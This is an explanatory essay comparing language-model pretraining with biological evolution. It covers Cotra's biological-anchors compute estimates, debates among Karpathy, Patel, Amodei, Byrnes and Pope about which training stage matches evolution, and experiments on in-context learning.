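# Language-model pretraining as a compressed substitute for biological evolution

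## Training stages and the biological anchors

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage in making a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model starts as billions of random numbers and becomes good at predicting what comes next in a text by working through trillions of words of mostly human writing. A child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, and learns a language from a tiny fraction of the words that such a model needs. Some AI researchers therefore compare pretraining with evolution. They compare later learning, such as picking up a task from instructions or improving by trial and error, with the learning a person does in a lifetime.

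The comparison bears on how much computing advanced AI will take. If developers have to repeat something like evolution's search, the computing will cost more than anyone can pay. If human writing lets them skip most of that search, the cost may be close to what they already spend. Much of this argument relies on estimates from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report converts the brain, the genome and evolutionary history into amounts of computer arithmetic. Understanding the conversion requires knowing how developers train a model and how they count the arithmetic involved.

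### From random weights to a working model

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, is a convenient example because OpenAI published both its size and the amount of text it was trained on. It is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns one list of numbers into another. Its adjustable multipliers are called weights, or parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, and a program sets them at random before training.

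The network takes in text as tokens, which are chunks of characters, often short words or pieces of longer ones. GPT-3 has a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. With random weights, each probability is about 1 in 50,000.

Pretraining improves the network's predictions one correction at a time. Given the first five words of "The capital of France is Paris", the network assigns a probability to "Paris". The loss, which measures the error, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is nearly 11 for a probability of 1 in 50,000 and zero for certainty. The training program then uses calculus to find how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight were slightly larger. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch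 of text. This procedure is called gradient descent. Almost any text can be used without labeling, because the next token in the document is the right answer. Because people wrote the text, pretraining is also a form of imitation learning, or training a model to reproduce recorded behavior. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in this way.

Pretraining produces a model that continues documents. Its developers can then freeze the weights and put it to use, and the model can still improve at a task by using material in the prompt. This is called in-context learning. For example, if a user types several English words with their French translations and then an English word alone, GPT-3 will usually supply the French, and it does better with a few examples than with none. The improvement doesn't carry over to the next user's prompt, because the weights haven't changed.

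Reinforcement fine-tuning changes the weights again, this time without a human document to copy. The developer gives the pretrained model a problem and has it generate a complete attempt, called a rollout. A reward then scores the attempt, based for example on whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. An update much like the one in pretraining makes the token choices in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring rollouts less probable. The feedback is much sparser than in pretraining, where every token provides a correction, because a rollout of several thousand tokens may receive only one score at the end. OpenAI applied a version of this stage to GPT-3 in 2022, using a second network trained on human ratings to supply the reward.

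The order of these stages was already fairly clear in July 2020, when Cotra sketched how a company might automate customer-service calls. The company would pretrain a model on internet text, fine-tune it on transcripts of real calls, run it on live ones, and keep improving it by reinforcement learning on ratings from customers or supervisors. For models that write code, she suggested rewards that developers now use widely, such as whether the program runs and whether it passes its unit tests.

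### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP, the unit of computation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is easily confused with FLOP, measures the speed of a chip or, in what follows, of a brain.

For pretraining there is a handy approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. When the network processes a token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out the corrections means running the calculation backwards through the network, and this costs about twice as much, because at each layer the program has to find the effect of the layer's weights on the loss and also the effect of the layer's inputs, which it needs for the layer below.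 That adds 4 FLOP per weight, for a total of 6.

For GPT-3 the rule gives

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters) × (3 × 10¹¹ tokens) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Google's 2022 model PaLM has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, so the rule gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This matches the figure that Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, quotes for PaLM in its summary of Cotra's report.

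The approximation ignores the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which is minor for short passages and grows with longer ones. For networks that use only a fraction of their weights on any given token, such as Google's GShard (which Cotra mentions), N should count only the weights in use. Reinforcement fine-tuning needs a separate calculation, since the model has to generate rollouts before it can be trained on them.

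### The brain as an existence proof

Cotra asked in what year an AI project might be able to afford the computation for a "transformative model", the TAI of her title. She means a single trained model that, with many copies at work, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, she described this as the world economy doubling about every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her question has two parts: how much computation such a model would take with the algorithms of 2020, and when somebody could pay for it. She uses the biological anchors to answer the first.

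Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra had no record to extrapolate from and used the human brain as a reference point instead. Epoch AI describes the brain's role in the argument as a "proof of concept", because people have general intelligence and some finite amount of computation went into producing it. Strictly, this shows only that one process with that much computation was enough. Engineers may be unable to match that process, or they may find one that needs much less computation. Cotra therefore has to add a judgment about how well human engineering compares with nature's. She told Filan that the things people design tend to be worse than their natural counterparts, though they are improving. Eyes resolve more detail than cameras and take less energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves do, but cost far more to manufacture.

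Some earlier AI forecasts also drew on biology. In the 1990s, writers such as Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed and asked when a machine that fast would be cheap. In the same interview, Cotra objects that they considered only the cost of the hardware. A computer that could run a human mind is of little use without the program, and her anchors estimate how much computation it would take to find that program.

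The amount of computation that "trained" the brain depends on where one starts counting, and Cotra considers six hypotheses. The last column gives her median estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What it equates with the cost of training | Median, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one human brain computes from birth to about age 32, with an allowance for worse engineering | 10²⁷ (10²⁸ after a later correction) |
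| Short-horizon neural network | Training a roughly brain-sized network that gets feedback after about half a minute | 10³¹ |
| Genome | Training a brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, on feedback that takes years | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium-horizon neural network | The brain-sized network again, with feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long-horizon neural network | The same network, with feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ |
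| Evolution | Everything that all nervous systems computed, from the first neurons to humans | 10⁴¹ |

Some secondary accounts give different numbers. Epoch AI's summary lists about 10³² for the short horizon and 10³⁷ for the long one, and later commentary sometimes gives 10⁴⁵ for evolution, whereas the report gives 10⁴¹. The estimates are imprecise. Cotra called them "very much in flux" in her covering post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), and her full distribution for the compute requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

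### The lifetime anchor

Cotra starts with the brain's computing speed, which she takes from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. As she summarized his central estimate for Filan, the brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each synapse fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps 1 to 10 FLOP, which gives a total of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Counting synapses may miss complicated processing inside neurons. But Cotra notes that the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so the processing inside a neuron would have to take more than a thousand times as much computation as a synaptic firing before it dominated the total. Carlsmith looked for such hidden computation and found most of the candidates implausible. Cotra still allows a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty in brain speed, which affects all six anchors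 directly or indirectly.

The rest is one multiplication. Cotra supposes that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is the raw biological figure, and Cotra's estimate for a machine is a thousand times higher. People who quote "the lifetime anchor" do not always specify which they mean.

She gives several reasons for the increase. Models already needed far more experience than a person gets. She estimates that GPT-3's 300 billion tokens amount to about 100 lifetimes at human reading speed, and that AlphaStar, DeepMind's expert-level StarCraft II program, had about 10,000 lifetimes of play. A larger network does more arithmetic per second of experience and also needs more experience, so a tenfold shortfall in efficiency at running the model becomes roughly a hundredfold shortfall in training it.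 Finally, human artifacts tend to take 10 to 1,000 times more energy to run than their natural counterparts, but 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make, and training looks more like making an artifact than running one.

Cotra's remaining reason bears most directly on the comparison with evolution. Babies may be born with what she calls "baked-in priors", meaning things a learner assumes or favors before it sees any data. A newborn's priors might include some grasp of faces, of how objects separate at their edges, of elementary physics, or of the structure of language. Someone training a network from random weights would have to either build these in by hand or give the network extra training at the start so that it could catch up. The raw 10²⁴ figure doesn't include the computation needed to reach the baby's starting point. As Cotra explained to Filan, the lifetime anchor is the right one if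 engineers can somehow write down the baby's learning algorithm and run it.

Cotra chose the factor of a thousand "somewhat arbitrarily" as a compromise, and she put a wide distribution around it with a long tail towards higher requirements. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP in 2019 without being transformative, and companies could easily have afforded larger runs had they expected a large return. Cotra therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to zero and reduced it for requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller reductions at higher values. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

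### The evolution anchor

At the other extreme, Cotra supposes that engineers would have to redo the search that produced the baby's learning algorithm, starting from something like a randomly connected network of a few dozen neurons and using methods hardly better than natural selection. Researchers often call the slow search that produces a learner the outer loop, and the learner's own faster learning the inner loop. The evolution anchor estimates how much computation the outer loop would take.

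The evolution anchor is the time since the first neurons multiplied by the average amount of computation that nervous systems were doing at any moment.

To estimate the time, Cotra notes that nearly all animals have neurons of some kind, so the first nervous systems probably appeared around when animals split from other complex life. She dates this to about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounds to 10¹⁶. In the interview with Filan, she gave a figure of 1.2 billion years. The difference hardly matters, since the longer period would raise her estimate by less than a factor of four.

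The average computation is where the guesswork comes in. Cotra builds it on nematodes, tiny worms that are among the most numerous animals on Earth. Estimates of their number run from 10²⁰ to 10²², and she takes 10²¹. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so she allows each worm 10,000 FLOP/s. Together they perform

10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

For comparison, seven billion humans at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10²⁴, about the same. But humans have been numerous for only an instant of this history, whereas Cotra thinks it likely that the population of animals with tiny nervous systems has stayed roughly level. So she lets the worms stand for the whole period and multiplies:

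10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra writes of what "our ancestors" computed, but her sum covers every nervous system alive at each moment, and almost none of those animals have human descendants. This total is correct if evolution is treated as a search, since the failures use as much computation as the successes. Uncertainty about the worm population alone changes the result by a factor of ten in either direction. Others have tried to bound the figure in different ways. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt start from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and propose a ceiling of 2 × 10⁴⁰.

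Cotra adjusts the median for the lifetime anchor but leaves the median for the evolution anchor at the biological estimate of 10⁴¹, a choice she admits is partly a fudge. She believes engineers could improve on natural selection in fairly simple ways. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals the environment can feed, not on how many an efficient search would need, and reproductive success is a noisy signal of ability that a well-designed test could replace. Both points argue for a figure below 10⁴¹. But the estimate may also leave things out, such as the evolution of the precursors of neurons and the simulation of early animals' DNA, which might take more compute than simulating their nervous systems. She treats the two sides as cancelling out and gives the distribution a longer tail toward lower amounts of compute.

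### The genome anchor

Evolution searched over genomes rather than directly over brains. Genomes are small, and each one then grew a large brain. In the genome anchor, the genome's information corresponds to the trained parameters, and each whole life corresponds to a training example. Cotra described this anchor to Filan as conceptually halfway between the other two. Under this anchor, engineers still have to find the contents of the genome, but they search about as efficiently as people train ordinary neural networks, which is much more efficient than natural selection.

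The estimate uses the same formula as her three neural-network anchors:

training compute = F × H × (K × Pᵅ)

F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. A language model's subjective second covers three or four words. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds must pass before anyone can tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Next-word prediction gives this feedback immediately, but natural selection takes years because the feedback depends on whether an animal reproduces. The bracketed term is the number of training examples. It grows with the number of parameters P, and Cotra fitted the constants K and α to data from existing networks, with α at about 0.8.

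She sets F at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. She reasons that a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which might lower F by a factor of ten, but that human designs tend to be roughly 100 times worse than natural ones.

She sets P to the number of bytes in the genome. The genome has about three billion base pairs, each of which can take one of four values, so four pairs fit in a byte and the total is 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes. She does not adjust this number and allows about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side.

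She spreads the probability for H between one and 32 subjective years. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is a little over five years, or about 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds.

One training example therefore takes 10¹⁶ × 1.7 × 10⁸ = 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the raw lifetime figure. Cotra's median for the genome anchor is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, enough for about 1.8 billion examples, or somewhat more than two for each byte of the genome. The anchor is thus the compute needed to run about two billion lives. The long-horizon neural network has the same F but needs more than ten thousand times as much compute, mainly because it has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, on the order of the number of synapses in the brain.

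Cotra doubted that anyone could soon build a model with a genome-like design. It would do millions of FLOP per parameter each time it runs, while a typical network does between 1 and 100. Researchers would need to know a good deal about how genes specify a brain, or invent something equally compact without that knowledge. She also argued from the mouse genome, which is about as large as a human's. If genome size determined the cost of training a model to learn how to learn, then a model a tenth the size of a mouse brain, able to pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does, should have cost about $2.25 million to train in 2020. People had tried to build such models and failed, which she counted as substantial evidence against the anchor. She had more sympathy for a looser reading, in which an ordinary large network learns most things from quick feedback and the genome indicates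 only how much it must learn from slow, lifelong feedback.

### Where actual training runs fall

OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest published estimate for any model released by the end of 2025, also from outsiders, is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. Newer models may well have used more. The last two columns below divide training compute by the raw lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP and by the 10²⁵ FLOP that Cotra estimates the world's nervous systems perform each second.

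| Training run | FLOP | Human lifetimes of brain computation | Time all nervous systems would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | 10²³ | 0.1 | 0.01 seconds |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 | 0.03 seconds |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 | 0.25 seconds |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 | 2 seconds |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 50 seconds |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁷ | 300 million years or more |

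Developers passed the raw lifetime figure around 2022. They have not clearly reached Cotra's estimate for a machine; Grok 4's training compute was half of 10²⁷ FLOP and a twentieth of 10²⁸. But her figures assume 2020 algorithms, and a FLOP produced more capability in 2025 than it did then, so the gap is smaller after adjusting for better algorithms and may have closed. The evolution anchor is more than fourteen orders of magnitude above the largest of these runs.

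A model trained with as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime may have learned from a very different amount of data, because total FLOP doesn't measure data. GPT-3 used only a third of a lifetime's computation, yet by Cotra's count it went through a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. This was possible because its training used about 3 × 10¹² FLOP per subjective second of text, some 300 times less than a brain uses per second of experience.

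Cotra herself argues against the evolution anchor using the kind of comparison in the last column. AlphaStar's entire training is equivalent to less than one second of evolutionary time. If machines needed as much computation as evolution did to reach a given level of ability, she observes, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. Instead, it beat strong human players. The mismatch is greater for GPT-4, which can write working programs after training equivalent to two seconds of evolutionary time. These comparisons need careful interpretation, however, because AlphaStar began its training by imitating recordings of human games and GPT-4 by imitating human text, so neither had to start where the first neurons did.

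## Which biological process pretraining is compared with

Pretraining on human text gives a language model a head start, much as evolution gives one to a newborn animal. People who make this comparison disagree about how similar the two are, and some think pretraining is more like childhood than evolution.

The idea of outer and inner loops in language models goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interpreted the loops biologically in October 2025, when he interviewed Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, for *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy had set out his own view earlier that month in *Animals vs Ghosts*. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, placed the training stages on a scale of human learning in Patel's interview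 *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Two older essays, Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) and Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), argue against equating training with evolution. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability.

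| Version | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of a lifetime | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining builds a learner | Pretraining | In-context learning | Patel; Brown and colleagues describe the loops without the biology |
| Pretraining provides a starting point | Pretraining, as a crude stand-in | Loosely, reinforcement fine-tuning | Karpathy |
| Training stages fall between biological ones | No exact match; pretraining and reinforcement fine-tuning lie between evolution and human learning | No exact match; in-context learning lies between long-term and short-term learning | Amodei |
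| Training is a lifetime | Engineers designing and tuning the learning algorithm | Pretraining and any later training | Byrnes; Pope |

### Pretraining as the outer loop

A figure near the start of the GPT-3 paper shows gradient descent working across many sequences of text, with in-context learning happening within each one. A sequence may repeat a small task, such as translating each word in a list. A model that picks up the pattern from the first few lines will predict the rest better, so gradient descent strengthens this ability. Brown and colleagues call the combined process meta-learning, or learning to learn.

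"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" doesn't mention evolution. It compares the model with people only in the inner loop, where the model works out a task from its prompt. A person can usually take on a new language task after a short instruction or a couple of examples, and the aim was a model that could do the same. The paper leaves open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one it met in pretraining, and its results suggest some of each. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent with only an instruction and 71.2 percent with many worked examples. Those examples were unlikely to contain the answer to the next question, so they probably helped the model recognize what kind of response to give. GPT-3 could also use an invented word in a sentence after seeing one definition of it. It could hardly have stored that word in advance, so only this second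 ability looks like something a person does by learning.

Patel compared pretraining with the evolution of the human brain. Models seemed most intelligent to him when they noticed a mistake partway through a problem and changed course within one context. He argued that gradient descent had produced this ability but that learning within the context ran by some other process, just as evolution shaped the brain but people learn by a process that isn't evolution. Karpathy did not fully agree, because he thought a network might run something like a small gradient descent internally. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on how people and neural networks combine familiar parts into new wholes, makes the more cautious point that the inner algorithm, which learns within the context, *can* have a different update rule and different built-in preferences from the outer one, which trains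 the network. Patel's comparison doesn't really depend on who is right. Even if the inner algorithm resembled gradient descent, it would still be a separate learning process, because it doesn't change the weights.

The order of events is harder to fit into the comparison. As Patel wrote in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), evolution used something like reinforcement learning to produce an animal that learns from reward and can also imitate others when that is useful. AI developers do the reverse, first building a pure imitator and then applying reinforcement learning to it. The resemblance he sees is in the two-level structure, not in the kind of feedback that drives the outer level.

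### Pretraining as a practical starting point

Karpathy wrote his essay in response to Patel's interview with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton wants to build a machine that learns from its own experience from the start, without first imitating web pages. As proof that this is possible, he points to animals such as squirrels, which learn without pretraining.

Karpathy thinks evolution has given the squirrel something equivalent to pretraining. A newborn zebra, for example, can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes, although running over open ground is a hard problem of perception and muscle control. A foal that began with random movements, as a reinforcement learner with random weights does, would fail. He concludes that evolution has already set much of the brain's wiring through DNA. He thinks much of what people call animal learning is either the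 brain maturing on schedule or the adjustment of a powerful system already present at birth.

An artificial network starts with billions of random weights and nothing like the DNA a foal inherits. Karpathy ran into this problem at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel that an agent mashing keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from, however much computing it uses. Developers now train such agents successfully by starting with a language model. Karpathy argues that they can't rerun evolution, but that internet documents are plentiful and provide feedback on every token. He says "Pretraining is our crappy evolution," meaning that it is a rough but feasible way to reach the point where reinforcement learning can start.

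He thinks the product differs from an animal. Animals may watch a demonstration, but nobody moves their muscles for them, whereas pretraining forces the correct output on the model at every step. He calls language models ghosts because they are purely digital and come from imitating documents people have left behind. In *The space of minds* (2025), he adds that the pressures shaping them differ too. Natural selection favored animals that could survive in a body and among rivals, where failing at any one task might be fatal. A language model is shaped by the statistics of human text, then by rewards on chosen problems, and then by whether users approve. Failing at one task, such as counting the letters in a word, is not fatal to a model, and he says this is why models can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. He leaves open whether further training will make the ghosts more like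 animals.

Patel said that evolution provides an algorithm for finding knowledge but very little of the knowledge itself, because a genome is too small to specify a brain's connections. Pretraining, by contrast, appears to provide the knowledge. Karpathy answered that during pretraining a model absorbs facts and, separately, develops internal circuits for tasks such as in-context learning. Only the circuits matter for his comparison with evolution. He suspects the facts are a handicap, because models rely on them and do badly on problems that differ from what is on the internet. He would like researchers to remove much of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core." His comparison depends on separating the circuits from the facts, and nobody in the exchange offered a measurement of how far that is possible.

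### Training stages between the biological ones

Patel raised a related objection with Amodei, paraphrasing what he took to be Sutton's view. He asked why companies would have to build special reinforcement-learning environments to teach a model to use Excel or a web browser if the model had the core of human learning.

Amodei replied that pretraining already raises the same puzzle as reinforcement learning, since models need far more text than people do. He attributed this difference to the human brain starting with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He therefore suggested placing both pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. The human scale runs from evolution through long-term and short-term learning to immediate reactions, and the model's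 stages need not match any of these exactly.

Amodei therefore treats reinforcement fine-tuning as a continuation of the evolution-like stage, whereas Karpathy places it after that stage. Amodei supported his view with the history of OpenAI's GPT models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of literary text, and it generalized poorly to other kinds of writing. Models began to generalize with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a broad sample of web pages. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same pattern as developers move from math contests to code and then to many other tasks. On his account, the environments that puzzled Patel are meant to produce a general learner, and teaching the model Excel is incidental.

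Amodei offered the ordering as a suggestion and said he didn't know the full answer. It is easy to accept partly because it rules out so little. Cotra's raw lifetime figure and her evolution anchor are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so a process between them could need almost any amount of computing that anyone has seriously proposed.

### Training as a lifetime

Byrnes was predicting how engineers would build AGI, and he defined the view he opposed quite narrowly, by three features. First, engineers run an automated outer algorithm that searches for an inner one. Second, the outer algorithm does the real design work, so the engineers can't say how the inner one works. Third, the inner algorithm is an AGI on its own, with the outer one switched off, just as a person can answer a question without further evolution. Byrnes expected AGI to have at most two of these features.

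He prefers an analogy in which the genome corresponds to a program's source code. If engineers write code that trains a network to play Pac-Man, the training run corresponds to a lifetime of learning and the trained player to an adult. The engineers take the place of evolution, which has no counterpart inside the machine.

Byrnes argues partly from history. People who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics and revised their designs, rather than breeding flying machines over many generations. People also wrote the learning algorithms in use in 2021, apart from some automated tuning of settings. He thinks this is because automated search works well for programs that need little compute to run but are too intricate to write by hand, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. It suits learning algorithms less well because a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and the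 principles behind them are fairly simple.

He then considers a search in which every trial begins with an empty mind, as every human life roughly does. Each trial might take weeks, months or more than a year to show whether the design was any good. Programmers would inspect each result and improve the design themselves rather than wait through thousands of such trials. They could save time by carrying the machine's knowledge from one trial to the next, but they would then have to design the structure that holds the knowledge, so they would again be the designers.

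That leaves a case in which the outer algorithm produces something that already knows a great deal and can keep learning unaided. Byrnes recognized that GPT-3 partly fit this description, and he called his argument here probably the weakest link in that part of the essay. He doubted this case for two reasons. First, if the training task is to read a biology textbook and answer questions, the more biology the model already knows, the less it gains from being able to learn from the book. Second, engineers would have to solve the central problem of AGI twice, once with gradient descent, which stores what it learns in weights, and again with an inner algorithm that stores it in the network's temporary activity. He thought they would more likely solve it once and leave the outer algorithm running while people used the system.

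Byrnes's last argument is about speed. An algorithm that a search finds inside a neural network can use only the network's operations. To sort a list, it must imitate sorting by multiplying matrices, when the same chip could sort the list directly. He expected a human-designed equivalent to run faster, possibly by orders of magnitude. This may well be true, but it concerns how fast the finished system runs and doesn't settle which biological process pretraining should be compared with.

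Language models have since advanced further along the path Byrnes thought least likely. Ordinary text turned out to address his worry about incentives. However much a model knows, it can't know in advance the name of a character in a new story or a term that an author has just defined, so learning from the earlier part of a document still improves its predictions of the later part. Patel likewise credits in-context learning to training on long sequences. Byrnes's doubt about open-ended learning has held up better. He noted that GPT-3's context was finite. In 2026 Amodei described models as adapting well within a million tokens, but Karpathy and Patel had both observed in late 2025 that models lacked continual learning, the lasting accumulation of skill during use.

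Pope instead starts from the fact that almost everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Natural selection then makes a slight change to the species' genes. Assuming two brain updates a second and a 20-year generation, Pope calculates about 1.2 billion steps of learning for each step of evolution. Human culture reduced this loss by letting people pass on some of what they had learned. He estimates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived each generation.

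Pope argues against the "sharp left turn," a predicted moment when something inside an AI begins to learn far faster than its training does and the AI's abilities leap ahead, as human abilities leapt ahead of evolution. He thinks developers have no comparable waste left to eliminate, because they put most of their computing into one large training run instead of millions of small ones that they then delete. He doubts that all of OpenAI's tuning of GPT-4's design used as much compute as the final run. Researchers have tried training with two levels, but one well-known method that used 10 to 40 times more compute on its inner loop performed about as well after others removed nearly all of that extra work. Pope concludes that a person's learning is a much better guide to AI training than evolution is.

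If in-context learning counts as the inner loop, however, pretraining partly resembles the wasteful pattern Pope describes. The model starts each sequence with an empty context, learns what it can, and loses it before the next small weight update. GPT-3's context held 2,048 tokens, so its inner loop ran for about 2,000 steps, compared with 1.2 billion for Pope's human. Even a million-token context allows less than a thousandth as many steps as the human gets. Pretraining also differs from evolution in that the weights keep much of what was in the text, whereas genes keep nothing that an animal learned. Pope's figures are a good reason not to expect a human-style leap, but they are compatible with Patel's narrower claim that one learning process can build another.

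The labels "inner loop" and "outer loop" don't settle which biological process pretraining corresponds to, because they are used inconsistently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats each phase of training as an inner loop and the developers' choices about what to carry forward as the outer loop, which is close to Byrnes's picture. For in-context learning, it calls the pretrained model the inner loop and says the prompt's examples guide the outer loop, which is roughly the reverse of Brown and colleagues' usage.

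### What "substitute" can mean

Someone who calls pretraining a substitute for evolution may mean that it plays the same role, supplying a prior from which later learning can proceed. They may mean that it inherits evolution's results, because people with evolved brains wrote the training text. Or they may mean that it uses far less computation. Andrew Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, makes the last two claims together, arguing that imitation lets developers inherit humanity's evolutionary and cultural history, which saves them an enormous amount of computation.

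A process can play the role of evolution, by producing a learner, without inheriting anything from human writing. Karpathy described to Patel an experiment in which researchers trained a network on sequences of number pairs, with the points in each sequence lying on a line. Given a few pairs from a new line and one more *x*, the network could supply the matching *y* without any change to its weights. Training had therefore produced a learner, on a tiny scale and with very little compute. The network inherited nothing from human writing, because its data consisted of numbers. A full simulation of natural selection from the first neurons onward would also produce learners without drawing on human writing, but Cotra estimates that it would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

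Pretraining could also pass on much of what evolved minds have produced without playing evolution's role of providing a starting point for learning. This would be true of a model that could recite every document it had read but could not use them to learn anything new. Byrnes's and Pope's position is a milder case. They can accept that a model takes in human knowledge from text, as a student does in a library, and still deny that reading is anything like evolution. For Byrnes, developers avoid needing as much computation as evolution used because people design the learning algorithm, and this would hold even if the training data contained no human text.

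Pretraining can also pass on only part of what evolution produced. A zebra foal can run because of evolution, but written descriptions of running don't contain the muscle control it requires. This complicates the comparison of compute. GPT-4's training compute is a minute fraction of the evolution anchor, but the anchor covers the search for everything nervous systems can do, including abilities nobody wrote down. If a transformative model needs some of those abilities, developers will have to produce them separately, and the compute used in pretraining is no guide to how much more that would take.

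## In-context learning as the counterpart of a lifetime

If pretraining takes the place of evolution, in-context learning has to stand in for what a person learns in a lifetime. Experiments since 2022 show fairly clearly that training a network to predict sequences can make it able to learn from its context. It is much less clear that such a network can learn anything like as much within one context as a person does over years.

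### How prediction can produce a learner

Pretraining adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over every position in every document. With θ for the full set of weights and x₁, x₂, … for a document's tokens, the training program looks for

the θ that minimizes the average of −ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) over all documents and positions t.

The model uses the same weights at every position, but the context before position t grows as t increases. Later tokens often depend on names and terms introduced earlier in the document, so weights that make use of them have a lower loss, and gradient descent moves toward such weights. The formula has no explicit term for in-context learning, which lowers the loss only because the average covers late positions as well as early ones.

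The objective therefore has an outer loop, which changes θ, and an inner loop, which runs with θ fixed. Progress in the inner loop is visible as the fall in loss from the beginning of a document to the end.

The inner loop is hard to study in real language models, because nobody knows which tasks a model has already met somewhere in trillions of words. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, got around this by training on numbers instead of text. They used a transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and almost all large language models, but a tiny one with 9.5 million weights. For each training sequence they invented a new function, which takes a list x of 20 random numbers, multiplies each by its own hidden coefficient, and adds up the results to give y. The transformer reads one pair after another and has to predict each y before seeing it.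 If M is its prediction, training looks for

the θ that minimizes the average of [M(x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ, yᵢ, xᵢ₊₁; θ) − yᵢ₊₁]² over random functions, random inputs and i = 0, 1, 2, …

This is the pretraining objective with squared error in place of the logarithm. Before the first pair, the best guess for y is zero. After 20 pairs, there are as many equations as unknown coefficients, so least squares, the textbook method for this problem, finds the function exactly.

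The trained transformer had an error of 0.02 after 20 pairs and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always guessing zero gives an error of 1. It hadn't simply memorized functions. It was trained on 32 million of them, and picking the best match for a new function would have left an error of about 0.2. A model that Garg and colleagues trained on only 10,000 functions did nearly as well, although the best match among those would have left an error of about 0.5.

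The learner was also fairly general. In one test, every example input had the same pattern of plus and minus signs and the final question had a different one, so looking for a similar earlier example didn't help. The error after 40 pairs rose only to 0.004. But tripling the size of the inputs raised it to 0.58, so the method worked best on numbers of roughly the size used in training.

A harder test used small decision trees, which reach a value through a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. After 100 examples the transformer's error was 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard program for learning trees. The transformer had an advantage that looks rather like an inherited one, since every tree in its training had the same depth and branched only on whether particular inputs were positive. When Garg and colleagues gave XGBoost just the signs of the inputs, its error fell to 0.31,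 still much higher than the transformer's.

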